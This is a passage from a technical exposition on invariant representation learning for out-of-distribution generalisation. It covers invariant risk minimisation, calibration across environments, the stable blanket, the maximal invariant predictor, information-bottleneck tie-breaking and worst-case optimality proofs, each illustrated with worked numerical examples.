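Peters and colleagues, like Koyama and Yamaguchi, use the stricter requirement. Peters and colleagues compare the full distribution of the prediction errors, so they would reject X1 here. Koyama and Yamaguchi excluded two problems from a set of benchmark tests because the noise in them changes in this way. *A robust assessment for invariant representations* (2024) treats equality of means as the minimum that all such methods share, and *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) also defines invariance as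 equality of means.

For a binary or one-hot label the distinction disappears, because E[Y|Φ] then gives the probability of every category, as Arjovsky also notes for discrete labels. The distinction remains if three categories are coded as 0, 1 and 2, because a label that is always 1 has the same mean as one that is 0 or 2 with equal probability.

### Averaging the prediction instead of the label

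Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, reverse the roles of prediction and label by keeping E[f(X)|Y] constant across environments instead of E[Y|f(X)]. This is class-conditional matching for the mean only.

Full mean invariance is hard to enforce, so the usual version of invariant risk minimisation allows only linear classifiers. With squared loss, the requirement then reduces to E[f(X)²] = E[f(X)Y] in each environment separately. Both sides can change from one environment to the next, so the equation no longer requires any quantity to be equal across environments. Huh and Baidya's simplified constraint instead requires E[f(X)Y] to be equal across environments. They prove that for linear predictors and suitably varied data, this constraint removes all spurious features if there are more training environments than spurious dimensions.

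The new constraint did clearly better than invariant risk minimisation on one task and about as well on another. The first task used images made from two overlaid wave patterns, a coarse one with a stable relation to the label and a fine one with an unstable relation. The new method classified 86% of the test images correctly, as many as a model trained without the spurious relation, while invariant risk minimisation with the same optimiser classified 77% correctly. On Colored MNIST, the new method scored 65% and invariant risk minimisation 66%.

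They acknowledge the limitation that P(Y) and the distribution of the invariant feature must not change. The two-feature example violates both requirements. Between e1 and e2, E[X1|Y = 1] moves from 0.9 to 0.931 while E[X2|Y] does not change, so the full form of their constraint would exclude the cause, X1, and keep the effect, X2.

### Calibration in every environment

In the Colored MNIST comparison, invariant risk minimisation had 66% accuracy but a test loss of about 1 bit, no better than always giving even odds. That can happen only if its stated probabilities are wrong. A forecast f(X) is calibrated in environment e if

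E[ Y | f(X) = α, E = e ] = α

for every forecast α that occurs there. Wald and colleagues describe a classifier that gives some patients a 90% chance of being ill. If 85% of them are ill in one hospital and 95% in another, the classifier may be relying on a spurious feature. With equal numbers of patients, the pooled data would look perfectly calibrated.

For a binary label, calibration in every environment is equivalent to the label condition, up to a relabelling of the forecasts. If the forecasts are calibrated in every environment, the true frequency among cases with forecast α is α in each one, so it is the same in all of them. Conversely, suppose this frequency is some c(α) in every environment. Replacing each forecast α with c(α) makes the forecasts calibrated everywhere, and it cannot raise the squared error, because c(α) is the conditional mean.

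In the two-feature example, the forecasts 0.9 and 0.1 from X1 are calibrated in all three environments. The same forecasts from X2 are calibrated in e1, slightly off in e2 and reversed in e3.

However, the equivalence applies to the forecast, not the features used to compute it. Across e1 and e3, a network could compute both X1 and X2 yet always output 0.5. This forecast would be calibrated, but the pair (X1, X2) would still not be in the invariance set.

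In fairness research, the label condition is called sufficiency, with a social group in place of the environment and a risk score in place of Φ. It means that people with the same score have the same chance of the outcome whichever group they belong to. The argument about label frequencies applies there too. If the outcome is more common in one group and every score can occur with either outcome, then the distribution of a score that satisfies sufficiency must differ between groups among people with the same outcome.

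In *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration*, Yoshida and Naganuma (2024) use calibration to measure how invariant a trained model is. They point out that a model can be invariant without being calibrated, for example if it is overconfident by 0.1 in every environment. So they measure how much the calibration error varies between environments. To compute the error, they group predictions by confidence, take the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps.

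Yoshida and Naganuma compared ordinary training with five versions of invariant risk minimisation on three image data sets, stopping training early to keep accuracies similar. Average test accuracy ranged only from 75.0% to 78.1%, but the average variance of the calibration error ranged from about 9 to 31. It was 13.35 for ordinary training and 31.07 for the basic form of invariant risk minimisation. Yoshida and Naganuma favour a version that also compresses the features, which had a variance of 9.36, although a game-theoretic version had a slightly lower variance of 9.22.

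This is a crude measure of invariance. In the hospital example, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.05 in both hospitals, so the variance is zero even though the label condition fails. Yoshida and Naganuma avoid this case by assuming that models are always overconfident. The variance can also be positive when the true frequency for each forecast is the same in every environment. If the gap is large for some forecasts and small for others, the average error changes whenever the mix of forecasts does.

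### Direct causes and other members of the set

The direct causes of Y satisfy the label condition as long as no environment acts on Y itself and the noise in Y is independent of those causes. The second requirement generally rules out hidden variables that influence both Y and one of its causes.

Peters and colleagues point out that the distribution of Y given an indirect cause need not be the same in every environment. If A influences B and B influences Y, an environment that changes how B responds to A will change P(Y|A), while P(Y|B) stays the same.

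An invariant set of variables can include effects of the label Y, so invariance does not show that a variable is a cause of Y. *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression* (2019) describes the stable blanket, an invariant set that is at least as useful for regression as any other invariant set. It consists of the direct causes of Y, the direct effects of Y that no environment disturbs, and the other direct causes of those effects. If the environments disturb nothing, the stable blanket contains everything that helps to predict Y. If they disturb every variable except Y, it contains only the direct causes. In the two-feature example, the stable blanket is {X1, X2} for e1 and e2 and shrinks to {X1} when e3 is added. *Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles* (2026) extends the idea to systems with unobserved variables and feedback.

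Taken together, the invariant sets of variables still give some causal information. *Active Invariant Causal Prediction* (2020) proves that a direct cause that some environment acts on belongs to every invariant set, and that every direct or indirect cause belongs to at least half of them. Appearing in half of the sets is by itself weak evidence that a variable is a cause, since X2 does so with e1 and e2, where the invariant sets are {X1} and {X1, X2}.

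The rule of Peters and colleagues selects only the variables common to all the invariant sets. With e1 and e2, it correctly selects X1. With e1 and e3, the empty set is also invariant, so the rule selects no variables and misses a true cause, though it avoids wrongly identifying any variable as a cause.

In image data, the direction of causation may be unclear. Huh and Baidya remark that Colored MNIST is equally consistent with the digit determining the label and the label determining the digit. Arjovsky and colleagues discuss both readings of real images in a dialogue at the end of their paper. The digit a writer meant determines the pixels, but when an annotator labels the image later, the pixels determine the label. In the second case, P(Y|X) is likely to be stable, and ordinary training has a good chance of working. An X-ray labeled with a biopsy result is different because the label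 doesn't come from the image.

### Selected variables and learned features

Invariant causal prediction considers only subsets of the measured variables. Koyama and Yamaguchi represent such a subset as a mask, a list of zeros and ones that multiplies the input to remove the unwanted entries. The same mask must be used for every input, so the approach is poorly suited to photographs.

The search would also be infeasible, because an MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels and so about 10²³⁶ subsets of pixels. Even with unlimited computing power, the search might find nothing, since, as Arjovsky and colleagues argue, causation happens between the things in front of the camera, not between pixels.

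A small example with mixed features shows the difficulty. Suppose that an instrument records A = X1 + X2 and B = X1 − X2 instead of X1 and X2. With all three environments, X1 is the only member of the invariance set. None of the four subsets of the recorded variables (A, B, both together and the empty set) passes, but the function (A + B)/2 recovers X1 and does pass. Pixels mix the properties of a scene in a far more complicated way, so the function that separates those properties has to be learned.

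However, the wider search weakens the link to causes. An experimenter could set X1, but a feature inside a neural network may combine several causes with an effect that the differences between training environments happened not to alter.

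## The maximal invariant predictor: the most informative member of the set

An invariance set can contain many representations, and some of them may be useless for prediction. The maximal invariant predictor is the member that shares the most information with the label:

Φ* = argmax I(Y;Φ) subject to I(Y;E|Φ) = 0,

where Φ ranges over all functions of the input X. The name covers both the representation Φ* and the prediction E[Y|Φ*] that follows from it.

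In the two-feature example with environments e1 and e2, five representations satisfy the constraint. The table shows how many bits of information each gives about the label and how many bits of uncertainty remain when both environments have equal weight.

| Representation | Bits about the label | Bits of uncertainty left |
|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0.526 | 0.469 |
| X1, with X2 only when X1 = 0 | 0.621 | 0.374 |
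| X1, with X2 only when X1 = 1 | 0.642 | 0.353 |
| The sum X1 + X2 | 0.737 | 0.258 |
| The pair (X1, X2) | 0.737 | 0.258 |

The pair and the sum are equally informative and rank above the other members of the set, so with these two environments the maximal invariant predictor uses the reviewer's overall verdict, X2. Adding e3, where the verdict usually contradicts the label, removes both of them and leaves only X1, which now provides 0.529 bits. The pair would still provide 0.548 bits in the pooled data from all three environments, so the constraint loses 0.019 bits on average.

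### Origins of the objective

The idea goes back at least to 2019, when the machine-learning researcher Ferenc Huszár responded to the method of Arjovsky and colleagues in a blog post, *Invariant Risk Minimization: An Information Theoretic View*. According to seminar slides on their paper, the post gives an information-theoretic formulation, then draws a comparison with the information bottleneck (a method for compressing representations), and finally shows a way to get from information to penalties on gradients. Koyama and Yamaguchi credit Huszár with the hypothesis that their result supports.

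Chang and colleagues formulated the problem in 2020 for explanations of text. The usual criterion in that field was to pick the short passage that shares the most mutual information with the label. They kept this criterion and also required Y ⊥ E | Φ, where Φ is the chosen passage. For beer reviews, they suggested using the brand as the environment, because some brands look better and others taste better.

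In the same year, Koyama and Yamaguchi allowed Φ to be any function of the input and called the task the "Maximal Invariant Predictor problem". They note that restricting Φ to masks recovers the objective for text. *Learning Robust Models Using the Principle of Independent Causal Mechanisms* (2020) also combined the mutual information between the label and a learned feature with a penalty for relations that differ between environments. In 2021, Liu and colleagues defined both the invariance set and the maximal invariant predictor.

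### Why the definition needs a maximum

Invariance alone does not make a representation useful. With e1 and e3, for example, X1, the constant and the agreement feature all pass the invariance test, but only X1 provides any information about the label (0.531 bits). A method that selected representations only for invariance could therefore forecast 50% for every review.

In their proofs, Koyama and Yamaguchi exclude such cases by also requiring that Y depend on Φ. This removes the constant and the agreement feature, but a representation carrying a thousandth of a bit of information about the label would still meet the requirement. Maximising I(Y;Φ) also excludes such weak representations when the set contains a more informative one.

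The constraint is just as necessary. Suppose a reader may keep only one of the two sentences in the beer example, and the data come from e1 and e2. The verdict X2 provides 0.528 bits about the label, slightly more than the 0.526 bits from the sentence about the smell. Maximising mutual information without the constraint would therefore select the verdict.

### Information as log loss

The best achievable log loss when predicting Y from Φ is H(Y) − I(Y;Φ). H(Y) is the same for every Φ, so maximising I(Y;Φ) is equivalent to minimising this loss. This makes the objective practical, because mutual information is difficult to estimate directly in high dimensions, but training a classifier to have a low log loss is routine.

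A lower log loss need not mean fewer mistakes. In e1 and e2, a classifier that uses only X1 is right 90% of the time. One that uses the pair is right with probability 81/82 when X1 and X2 agree, which happens 82% of the time, and half the time when they disagree:

0.82 × 81/82 + 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.90.

So the two classifiers are equally accurate, and accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer the pair. But the pair provides 0.211 more bits, which give a better indication of which predictions to trust. This improvement also lowers the squared error from 0.090 to 0.055.

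### The constraint as a loss gap

The constraint can also be stated in terms of loss. Chang and colleagues compare two models that predict Y from the same representation Φ, one of which also receives the environment E. With unlimited data and flexible enough models, their log losses differ by I(Y;E|Φ), so the constraint holds exactly when knowing the environment does not reduce the loss.

The chain rule for mutual information connects this gap to the objective. One can count the information in Φ and E together in either order:

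I(Y;Φ,E) = I(Y;Φ) + I(Y;E|Φ) = I(Y;E) + I(Y;Φ|E).

For a member of the invariance set, the gap I(Y;E|Φ) is zero, so

I(Y;Φ) = I(Y;E) + I(Y;Φ|E).

The term I(Y;E) doesn't depend on the representation, so the member of the set with the most information about the label in the pooled data also has the most within environments, on average. The equation also implies that every member must provide at least I(Y;E) bits about the label. In e1 and e2 that minimum is 0.0047 bits, which rules out a constant representation.

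Many training methods replace the constraint with a penalty and minimise

H(Y|Φ) + λ I(Y;E|Φ),

where λ sets the price of each bit of gap. The right price varies a good deal between problems. With all three environments, X1 beats the pair once λ is above about 0.1, since the pair saves 0.019 bits of loss but has a gap of 0.192 bits. When the choice is between the two single sentences in e1 and e2, λ must be about ten times as large. There the verdict saves 0.00166 bits and has a gap of 0.00168 bits, so X1 wins only if λ is at least 0.99.

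### Two kinds of shift and two kinds of error

The same chain rule separates two ways in which data can change. Federici, Tomioka and Forré (2021), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts*, apply it to a variable that records whether a case belongs to the training data or the test data. With the environment E in its place, the rule is

I(X,Y;E) = I(X;E) + I(Y;E|X).

The left side measures how much the joint distribution of inputs and labels varies. The term I(X;E) measures covariate shift, a change in which inputs occur, and I(Y;E|X) measures concept shift, a change in how the label depends on the input. Between e1 and e2, the covariate shift is 0.007 bits and the concept shift is zero. Between e1 and e3, the covariate shift is 0.320 bits and the concept shift is 0.211 bits, for a total of 0.531 bits.

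The split also works with Φ in place of X. The maximal invariant predictor requires the concept shift I(Y;E|Φ) to be zero but does not constrain I(Φ;E). Marginal matching, the condition behind domain-adversarial training, instead requires I(Φ;E) to be zero and leaves I(Y;E|Φ) unconstrained.

Federici and colleagues prove that concept shift sets a lower bound on the error of any model. They measure error as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true label probabilities given X and the model's, so a model with zero error predicts the true probabilities, even if the label itself remains uncertain. If the training and test data have equal weight, the errors on the two add up to at least twice the concept shift between them. A model that uses both features and fits e1 perfectly must therefore have an error of at least 0.42 bits in e3. Its actual error there is 1.14 bits.

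For a representation that is a fixed function of the input, they divide the test error into two parts: the information about the label that the representation discards, and the mismatch between the forecast learned in training and the correct forecast from the same representation in the test data. The table shows both parts for forecasts learned in e1 and used in e3.

| Representation | Information discarded | Mismatch | Total error in bits |
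|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.742 | 0 | 0.742 |
| X1 | 0.211 | 0 | 0.211 |
| X2 | 0.211 | 2.536 | 2.747 |
| X1 and X2 | 0 | 1.136 | 1.136 |

The constraint removes the mismatch, and choosing the most informative representation that satisfies it keeps the discarded information small. X1 has the lowest total even though it discards more information than the pair does. Federici and colleagues therefore look for the most informative representation with the least concept shift, which is close to the maximal invariant predictor. The main difference is that they are concerned with the shift between training and test data, whereas a learner can measure only the shift between known environments. They prove that I(Y;E|Φ) is an upper bound on the training–test shift if the choice of training cases depends only on E and independent noise.

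### How far the maximiser is unique

The tie between the pair and the sum shows that more than one representation can reach the maximum. Photographs contain many other examples. Suppose that a camera adds random speckle N that has nothing to do with the animal, the label or the environment. Then

I(Y;Φ,N) = I(Y;Φ) and I(Y;E|Φ,N) = I(Y;E|Φ).

If Φ is a maximal invariant predictor, so is Φ together with the speckle. Both give the same prediction for every photograph.

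Under one further assumption, that prediction is the only possible one. Koyama and Yamaguchi assume that the invariance set has a member Φ₀ from which one can compute all the others. Discarding detail cannot add information, so Φ₀ reaches the maximum. Let Φ be another member that also reaches it. Since Φ is a function of Φ₀,

I(Y;Φ₀) = I(Y;Φ) + I(Y;Φ₀|Φ).

The two amounts of information are equal, so the last term is zero. Once Φ is known, Φ₀ adds no information about the label, and P(Y|Φ₀) = P(Y|Φ) for every input that can occur. In one version of their proof, Koyama and Yamaguchi also conclude that the representations themselves are equivalent. The two-feature example contradicts this, because a sum of 1 does not determine the pair, but it does not affect their conclusion about the prediction.

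Under this assumption, the choice also doesn't depend on how the environments are weighted, as long as every weight is positive. Changing the weights changes how many bits each member provides, but a member that contains all the others still provides the most. Without such a member, two maximisers can give different predictions.

Among representations that give the same prediction, the prediction itself is the simplest. It provides as much information about the label as any of the others, and we can compute it from any of them. With e1 and e2, the predicted probability of a positive rating takes only three values, 0.988, 0.5 and 0.012. The sum X1 + X2 distinguishes exactly these three cases.

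### When the invariant features say everything

Ties have more serious consequences when the invariant features contain everything the input reveals about the label. Suppose the animal's shape determines whether the label is cow or camel. As in the cat and dog example, every representation that includes the shape is then in the invariance set. Each provides the maximum of H(Y) bits about the label, so the whole photograph is among the tied representations.

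Liu and colleagues build this situation into their main assumption, which is that the label is a function of Φ* plus noise that is independent of the whole input. If that holds in each environment, the rest of the input adds no information about the label beyond what Φ* provides, so the entire input X is in the invariance set and ties with Φ* for the maximum. The two-feature example violates the assumption because the verdict X2 carries information about the noise in the label.

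Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, call invariant features fully informative if Y ⊥ X | Φ in every environment, and partially informative otherwise. In the original Colored MNIST they are partially informative, because the colour contains information about the randomly flipped labels that the digit lacks. Invariant risk minimisation did much better than ordinary training on that data set, but no better on a variant in which the uncoloured digit is fully informative. Ahuja and colleagues argue that most data sets with human labels resemble the variant, since annotators look at the object and ignore its surroundings. Blurred pictures are an exception, because the annotator may use the background to guess what the object is.

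A tie matters because the tied maximisers are certain to agree only on inputs that occur in training, and may make different predictions in new environments. If no training photograph shows a cow on a beach, the training distribution does not define the probability of "cow" given the shape of a cow and a beach. A model that uses both features can assign any probability in that case and still be a maximiser.

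Ahuja and colleagues demonstrate the problem with two binary features. The invariant feature x_inv is 0 or 1 with equal probability and always equals the label. The spurious feature x_spu matches it with a probability above one half that differs between environments. A linear classifier predicts label 1 when

w_inv (x_inv − ½) + w_spu (x_spu − ½) ≥ 0.

Each bracket is ½ or −½ in training, so every classifier with w_inv greater than |w_spu| classifies every training input correctly. But a classifier with w_inv = 2 and w_spu = 1 can fail in a new environment where x_spu can be 5. An input with x_inv = 0 and x_spu = 5 gives −1 + 4.5 = 3.5, so the classifier wrongly predicts 1. Only a classifier with w_spu = 0 is safe for every value of the spurious feature. More training environments of the same kind, even infinitely many, would not help, because all of these classifiers would have zero error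 in each one.

### The information bottleneck as a tie-breaker

As a remedy, Ahuja and colleagues propose preferring the most compressed representation. The information bottleneck, which Tishby and colleagues introduced in 2000, limits how much information a representation retains about its input. When the representation is a fixed function of a discrete input, this amount, I(X;Φ), equals the representation's entropy, H(Φ). Ahuja and colleagues' version looks for the invariant predictor with the lowest entropy among those whose training error is below a chosen threshold.

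In Liu and colleagues' cat and dog example, three representations each provide the full bit of information about the label in the training data. The animal feature alone has an entropy of 1 bit, the animal feature with the photographer's signature has 2 bits, and the whole photograph has 2.47 bits. The bottleneck selects the animal feature because it has the lowest entropy.

It also breaks the tie between the linear classifiers. With w_spu = 0, the classifier's score takes two values and has an entropy of 1 bit. With any other w_spu that still gives zero error, the score takes four values, and its entropy is 1.47 bits if the spurious feature matches the invariant one 90% of the time.

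Compression cannot replace the invariance constraint when the invariant features are only partially informative. Federici and colleagues point out that discarding information without regard to the environment can increase concept shift. In the two-feature example with all three environments, the pair has a gap of 0.192 bits. Dropping either feature compresses the representation by a similar amount, but dropping X2 reduces the gap to zero, while dropping X1 raises it to 0.480 bits.

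The theorem of Ahuja and colleagues covers linear classification with fully informative features. The label depends on which side of a fixed plane the invariant features lie, apart from random flips with a probability q below one half, and the input is an invertible linear mixture of invariant and spurious features. The theorem has these further conditions:

- The invariant features are bounded, and a gap separates the two classes.
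- Every value that the invariant features take in a new environment also occurs in some training environment.
- In training, the spurious features are a linear function of the invariant ones plus independent, bounded, continuous noise.

Under these conditions, the lowest-entropy invariant predictor with a training error of at most q has an error of q in every environment, which is the best possible. This holds even if the spurious features take values in new environments that they never took in training. Without the entropy term, both ordinary training and invariant risk minimisation can fail.

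The second condition is called support overlap, and every algorithm needs it. Suppose the invariant features are two numbers, and all training cases lie near (1, 1), with label 1, or near (−1, −1), with label 0. The sign of the first number predicts the label perfectly, and so does the sign of the second. The two rules would disagree on cases near (1, −0.5) in a new environment, but the training data give no reason to prefer either one. Compression cannot help, because both rules use only invariant features. Linear regression doesn't have this problem, because the slope that fits the training data also applies outside their range.

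The theorem depends heavily on the restriction to linear representations. The classifier with w_inv = 2 and w_spu = 1 could instead use its final answer, 0 or 1, as the representation rather than its score. This representation has an entropy of 1 bit and equals the label throughout training, exactly as x_inv does. The bottleneck then gives no reason to prefer x_inv, although the classifier still fails when x_spu is 5. Entropy depends only on the training distribution, so it is the same for any two functions that agree on every training input. For neural networks, then, compression may favour the right features, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

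In the linear setting, Ahuja and colleagues recorded error rates of 42% for ordinary training and 45% for invariant risk minimisation on a synthetic classification task with fully informative features. Adding the entropy term reduced both to zero, so the invariance constraint was unnecessary on this task. On a regression task with partially informative features, the entropy term made little difference, and invariant risk minimisation without it had the lowest error.

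### The stable blanket

Research on causal graphs produced a similar object at about the same time. *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression* considers the subsets of the measured variables for which the mean of Y given the subset is the same in every environment, and looks for those with the lowest pooled squared error. This is the maximal invariant predictor with subsets in place of functions, mean invariance in place of independence, and squared error in place of log loss.

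The paper proves that the stable blanket is such an optimal subset if the causal graph has no cycles and no environment acts directly on Y. The stable blanket consists of the direct causes of Y, its undisturbed direct effects and the other causes of those effects. Its definition includes a preference for small sets, much like the information bottleneck, so it never includes a pure noise variable.

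The maximal invariant predictor can predict better than the causes alone, as a linear example shows. Let Y = X1 + noise, and let X2 and X3 each equal Y plus noise, where X1 and all the noises have variance 1. Each environment shifts X2 by a different amount and leaves X3 alone, so the stable blanket is {X1, X3}. The best prediction from this set is the average of X1 and X3. Its mean squared error is 0.5, compared with 1 for a prediction from the cause X1 alone, which means that adding X3 gives half a bit more information about Y.

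Suppose now that nobody has measured X3. If the shifts in X2 average zero and have variance V across environments, ordinary regression on the pooled data gives the weights

(1 + V)/(2 + V) for X1 and 1/(2 + V) for X2.

With no shifts, both weights are 0.5. At V = 8 they are 0.9 and 0.1, and at V = 98 they are 0.99 and 0.01. *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression* proves more generally that, in linear models, the weights of all variables outside the stable blanket go to zero as the shifts grow. The constraint therefore matters most when the training environments differ only mildly and a future environment may differ more.

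The optimal subset need not be unique, because adding irrelevant variables does not harm prediction when data are unlimited. With limited data, subsets that are almost equally good are also hard to tell apart. The paper's method therefore scores every subset for stability and predictive accuracy, keeps those that pass both thresholds, and averages their predictions.

The motivating data came from the livers of mice on low-fat and high-fat diets, and diet was the environment. The label was the level of the protein from Hmgcs1, a gene involved in making cholesterol, and the candidate predictors were the protein levels of thousands of other genes in 315 samples. Many of the genes the method selected belonged to the known cholesterol pathway or a neighbouring one. The method also separated genes whose relation to Hmgcs1 was the same on both diets from those whose relation changed.

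## When an invariant representation gives the lowest worst-case risk

Koyama and Yamaguchi prove that if a given member Φ of the invariance set satisfies what they call the controllability condition, the prediction E[Y|Φ] is worst-case optimal, even against predictors that use the whole input. This connects invariance to worst-case risk, which is not part of the definition of the maximal invariant predictor. The theorem does not show that maximising mutual information finds such a Φ.

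### The controllability condition

A member Φ of the invariance set satisfies the condition if every environment e has a counterpart e′ in the same collection such that

- Φ has the same distribution in e′ as in e, and
- Y ⊥ X | Φ in e′, so that the rest of the input adds no information about the label once Φ is known.

Call e′ the controlled counterpart of e. An environment can be its own counterpart.

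Koyama and Yamaguchi illustrate this with two photographs. One shows a dog on grass, and Φ is the dog's appearance. Suppose wind and lighting are the only conditions that affect how the dog looks. A photographer can take the dog to a studio, reproduce the wind and light, and photograph it in front of a blank screen. The dog looks the same in both pictures, but the studio picture has no background to help identify the dog.

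The example has one dog, but the condition is about distributions. A studio is a controlled counterpart of a meadow only if the animals photographed there have the same mix of shapes, coats and poses as those in the meadow. The condition does not restrict the meadow itself, so grass may be excellent evidence of the label there, as long as the collection of environments also includes the studio.

In the formal version, Koyama and Yamaguchi split the environment into two independent parts, one that fixes the distribution of Φ and one that covers everything else. They require that for every setting of the first part, some setting of the second makes the rest of the input useless. In the informal version, they describe e′ only as "a modified version" of e, so it is easy to miss that the modification must leave the distribution of Φ unchanged. The theorem is false without that requirement.

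Suppose that half the animals are cows and half are camels, and that Φ takes three values: cow shape, camel shape and blur. A clear shape identifies the animal, and a blur leaves the two equally likely. In the field, 90% of the pictures are blurred, but the background matches the animal 90% of the time. In the studio, only 10% are blurred and the background is blank. Nothing beyond Φ helps in the studio, yet predicting from Φ alone gives an expected log loss of 0.9 bits in the field and 0.1 in the studio. A predictor that also uses the background when there is one has a loss of 0.42 bits in the field and 0.1 in the studio, so its worst-case loss is less than half as large. If 90% of the studio pictures were blurred, both predictors would have a loss of 0.9 bits there, and their worst-case losses would be equal.

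### The proof

Let m(Φ) = E[Y|Φ], and let f be any rival predictor, which may use the whole input. The loss is either squared loss or log loss. Let e be any environment and e′ its controlled counterpart.

1. In e′, the conditional mean of Y given the whole input is m(Φ), because the rest of the input adds nothing and P(Y|Φ) is the same everywhere. No predictor has a lower risk than the conditional mean, so Rₑ′(f) ≥ Rₑ′(m).
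2. The joint distribution of Φ and Y is the same in both environments, since P(Φ,Y|e′) = P(Y|Φ) P(Φ|e′) = P(Y|Φ) P(Φ|e) = P(Φ,Y|e). The risk of m depends only on this joint distribution, so Rₑ′(m) = Rₑ(m).
3. Together these give Rₑ′(f) ≥ Rₑ(m). For every environment e, then, the rival has some environment where it does at least as badly as m does in e. Choosing the e that is worst for m shows that the worst-case risk of f is at least that of m. ∎

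Koyama and Yamaguchi give a slightly longer proof of the theorem, for Bregman losses that are convex in both arguments. A Bregman loss is the gap between a convex function and its tangent; squared loss and log loss are both examples. The proof first averages the competing predictor's outputs over all inputs with the same value of Φ, and uses convexity to show that this averaging cannot raise the risk.

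The argument above never averages predictions, so it doesn't need convexity. It works for any loss that the true conditional mean minimises, the same class that Kühne and colleagues cover in a similar theorem for causal graphs. It also works for the error rate if we replace m(Φ) with the most probable label given Φ, because P(Y|X) equals P(Y|Φ) in e′, so the best decision depends only on Φ.

The second step needs the full label distribution to be invariant, not just its mean. Let Y = X1 + N, where the noise N has mean zero and is independent of X1. In the first environment, N has variance 20 and a second feature X2 equals N. In the second, N has variance 10 and X2 is unrelated noise with variance 1. The mean of Y given X1 is X1 in both environments. Predicting X1 gives a mean squared error of 20 in the first environment and 10 in the second, whereas predicting X1 + X2/2 gives 5 and 10.25.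 The second predictor has the lower worst-case error because Y is easier to predict from X1 in the second environment than in the first.

### The two-feature example

In the two-feature example, X1 matches the label with probability 0.9 and X2 with probability q. The table gives the expected log loss, in bits, of three forecasts at different values of q. One forecast uses X1 alone. The other two use both features, and one is the best possible forecast when q = 0.9, the other when q = 0.8. The losses do not depend on P(X1 = 1).

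| Forecast | q = 1 | q = 0.9 | q = 0.8 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.1 | q = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 alone | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.469 |
| Both, fitted at q = 0.9 | 0.116 | 0.258 | 0.400 | 0.826 | 1.394 | 1.536 |
| Both, fitted at q = 0.8 | 0.206 | 0.285 | 0.364 | 0.602 | 0.919 | 0.998 |

Suppose first that q can be anything from 0 to 1. At q = 0.5, X2 carries no information about the label. Every environment therefore has a controlled counterpart with q = 0.5 and the same P(X1 = 1), so the theorem applies and X1 is worst-case optimal. The forecast fitted at q = 0.9 has a risk of 0.258 bits there, much lower than that of X1, but its risk rises to 1.39 bits at q = 0.1 and 1.54 bits at q = 0. Always giving even odds would have a risk of 1 bit.

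Now suppose that q ranges only from 0.8 to 1. X2 is then informative in every environment, so no controlled counterpart exists. The forecast fitted at q = 0.8 has its worst-case risk, 0.364 bits, at q = 0.8. No predictor can do better there, so this forecast is worst-case optimal. Predicting from X1 alone still has a risk of 0.469 bits, so X1 is no longer worst-case optimal, although it is still in the invariance set.

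X1 and its relation to the label are the same in both cases. The cases differ only in the set of environments over which the worst case is taken, and that set determines whether the invariant forecast is the best one.

As the lowest possible q falls toward 0.5, the worst-case optimal forecast gradually relies less on X2. Above 0.5, it uses both features but gives X2 only as much weight as that lowest value justifies. Its worst-case risk is 0.425 bits if q can fall to 0.7 and 0.458 bits if q can fall to 0.6. In the second case, the worst-case risk of using X1 alone is only 0.011 bits higher. At 0.5, the optimal forecast uses X1 alone. Someone who is unsure whether X2 could become useless therefore loses little worst-case performance by ignoring it, but may lose more in an ordinary environment. At q = 0.9, for example, the risk of using X1 alone is 0.211 bits higher than that of the best forecast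 from both features.

Kamath and colleagues compute the same trade-off for squared loss (halved, with labels coded as 1 and −1). X1 is right 90% of the time, and X2 is right 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. The pooled forecast, which minimises average training loss, has a loss of 0.15 in the first environment and 0.16 in the second, slightly below the 0.18 for X1 alone. If X2 is right only 10% of the time, the pooled forecast's loss rises to 0.28, while the loss for X1 alone stays at 0.18. The gap is much wider with the frequencies of Colored MNIST, where X1 is right only 75% of the time. When X2 is right 10% of the time in that setting, the pooled forecast has a loss of 0.985, compared with 0.375 for X1 alone and 0.5 for a forecast that uses neither feature.

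### The condition is sufficient but not necessary

The abstract of Koyama and Yamaguchi describes their conditions as necessary for worst-case optimality, but their theorem proves only that the controllability condition is sufficient. The two-feature example shows that it is not necessary. Suppose the only environments are e1 and e3, where X1 equals 1 with probability 0.5 and q is 0.9 in e1 and 0.1 in e3. Neither is a controlled environment, because X2 is strongly informative in both.

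X1 is still worst-case optimal. The larger of a predictor's two risks is at least their average, which equals its risk on an equal mix of the two environments. In this mix, X2 matches the label half the time, whatever the value of X1. Every predictor therefore has a risk of at least 0.469 bits on the mix, and so in at least one of the environments.

This argument works in general, since a predictor's risk on a mixture of environments is the weighted average of its risks in each. The controlled counterpart can therefore be a mixture, even if that mixture never occurs as an environment itself. In the two-feature example, X1 is worst-case optimal whenever environments with the same P(X1 = 1) have values of q on both sides of 0.5.

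The condition is also stronger than necessary when the invariant forecast has the same risk in every environment, as the forecast from X1 does. One controlled environment is then enough, because every predictor's risk there is at least as high as the invariant forecast's risk in any environment. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020) relies on a result of this kind for regression with hidden variables that affect both X and Y. The label is f(X) plus noise, and the hidden variables can make the noise depend on X. The result, as stated in *Causality and Generalizability* (2021), is that the causal function f has the lowest worst-case risk if at least one of the possible interventions breaks this dependence. The squared error of f is the same under all the interventions because intervening on X does not change the noise in Y.

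Kühne and colleagues prove that a limit can also replace an exact counterpart. In the linear example with Y = X1 + noise, let X2 = Y + noise + shift, where the shift is random and normal with mean zero and variance V, and the other terms have variance 1. The lowest possible squared error using both features is (1 + V)/(2 + V), which is 0.9 at V = 8 and 0.99 at V = 98. This is always below 1, the error from using X1 alone, so no environment is exactly controlled. But if V can grow without limit, every other predictor has a worst-case error of at least 1, so predicting with X1 alone is worst-case optimal. If V is at most 8, predicting 0.9·X1 + 0.1·X2 has a worst-case error of 0.9, which is lower than the error from X1 alone.

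### A stronger premise: shuffling the other variables

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues had already proved a similar theorem for subsets of variables and squared loss. Let S be an invariant subset, X_S the variables in it and X_N the remaining ones. Their proof starts from any environment with density q and builds a new one with density

p(x, y) = q(x_S, y) · q(x_N).

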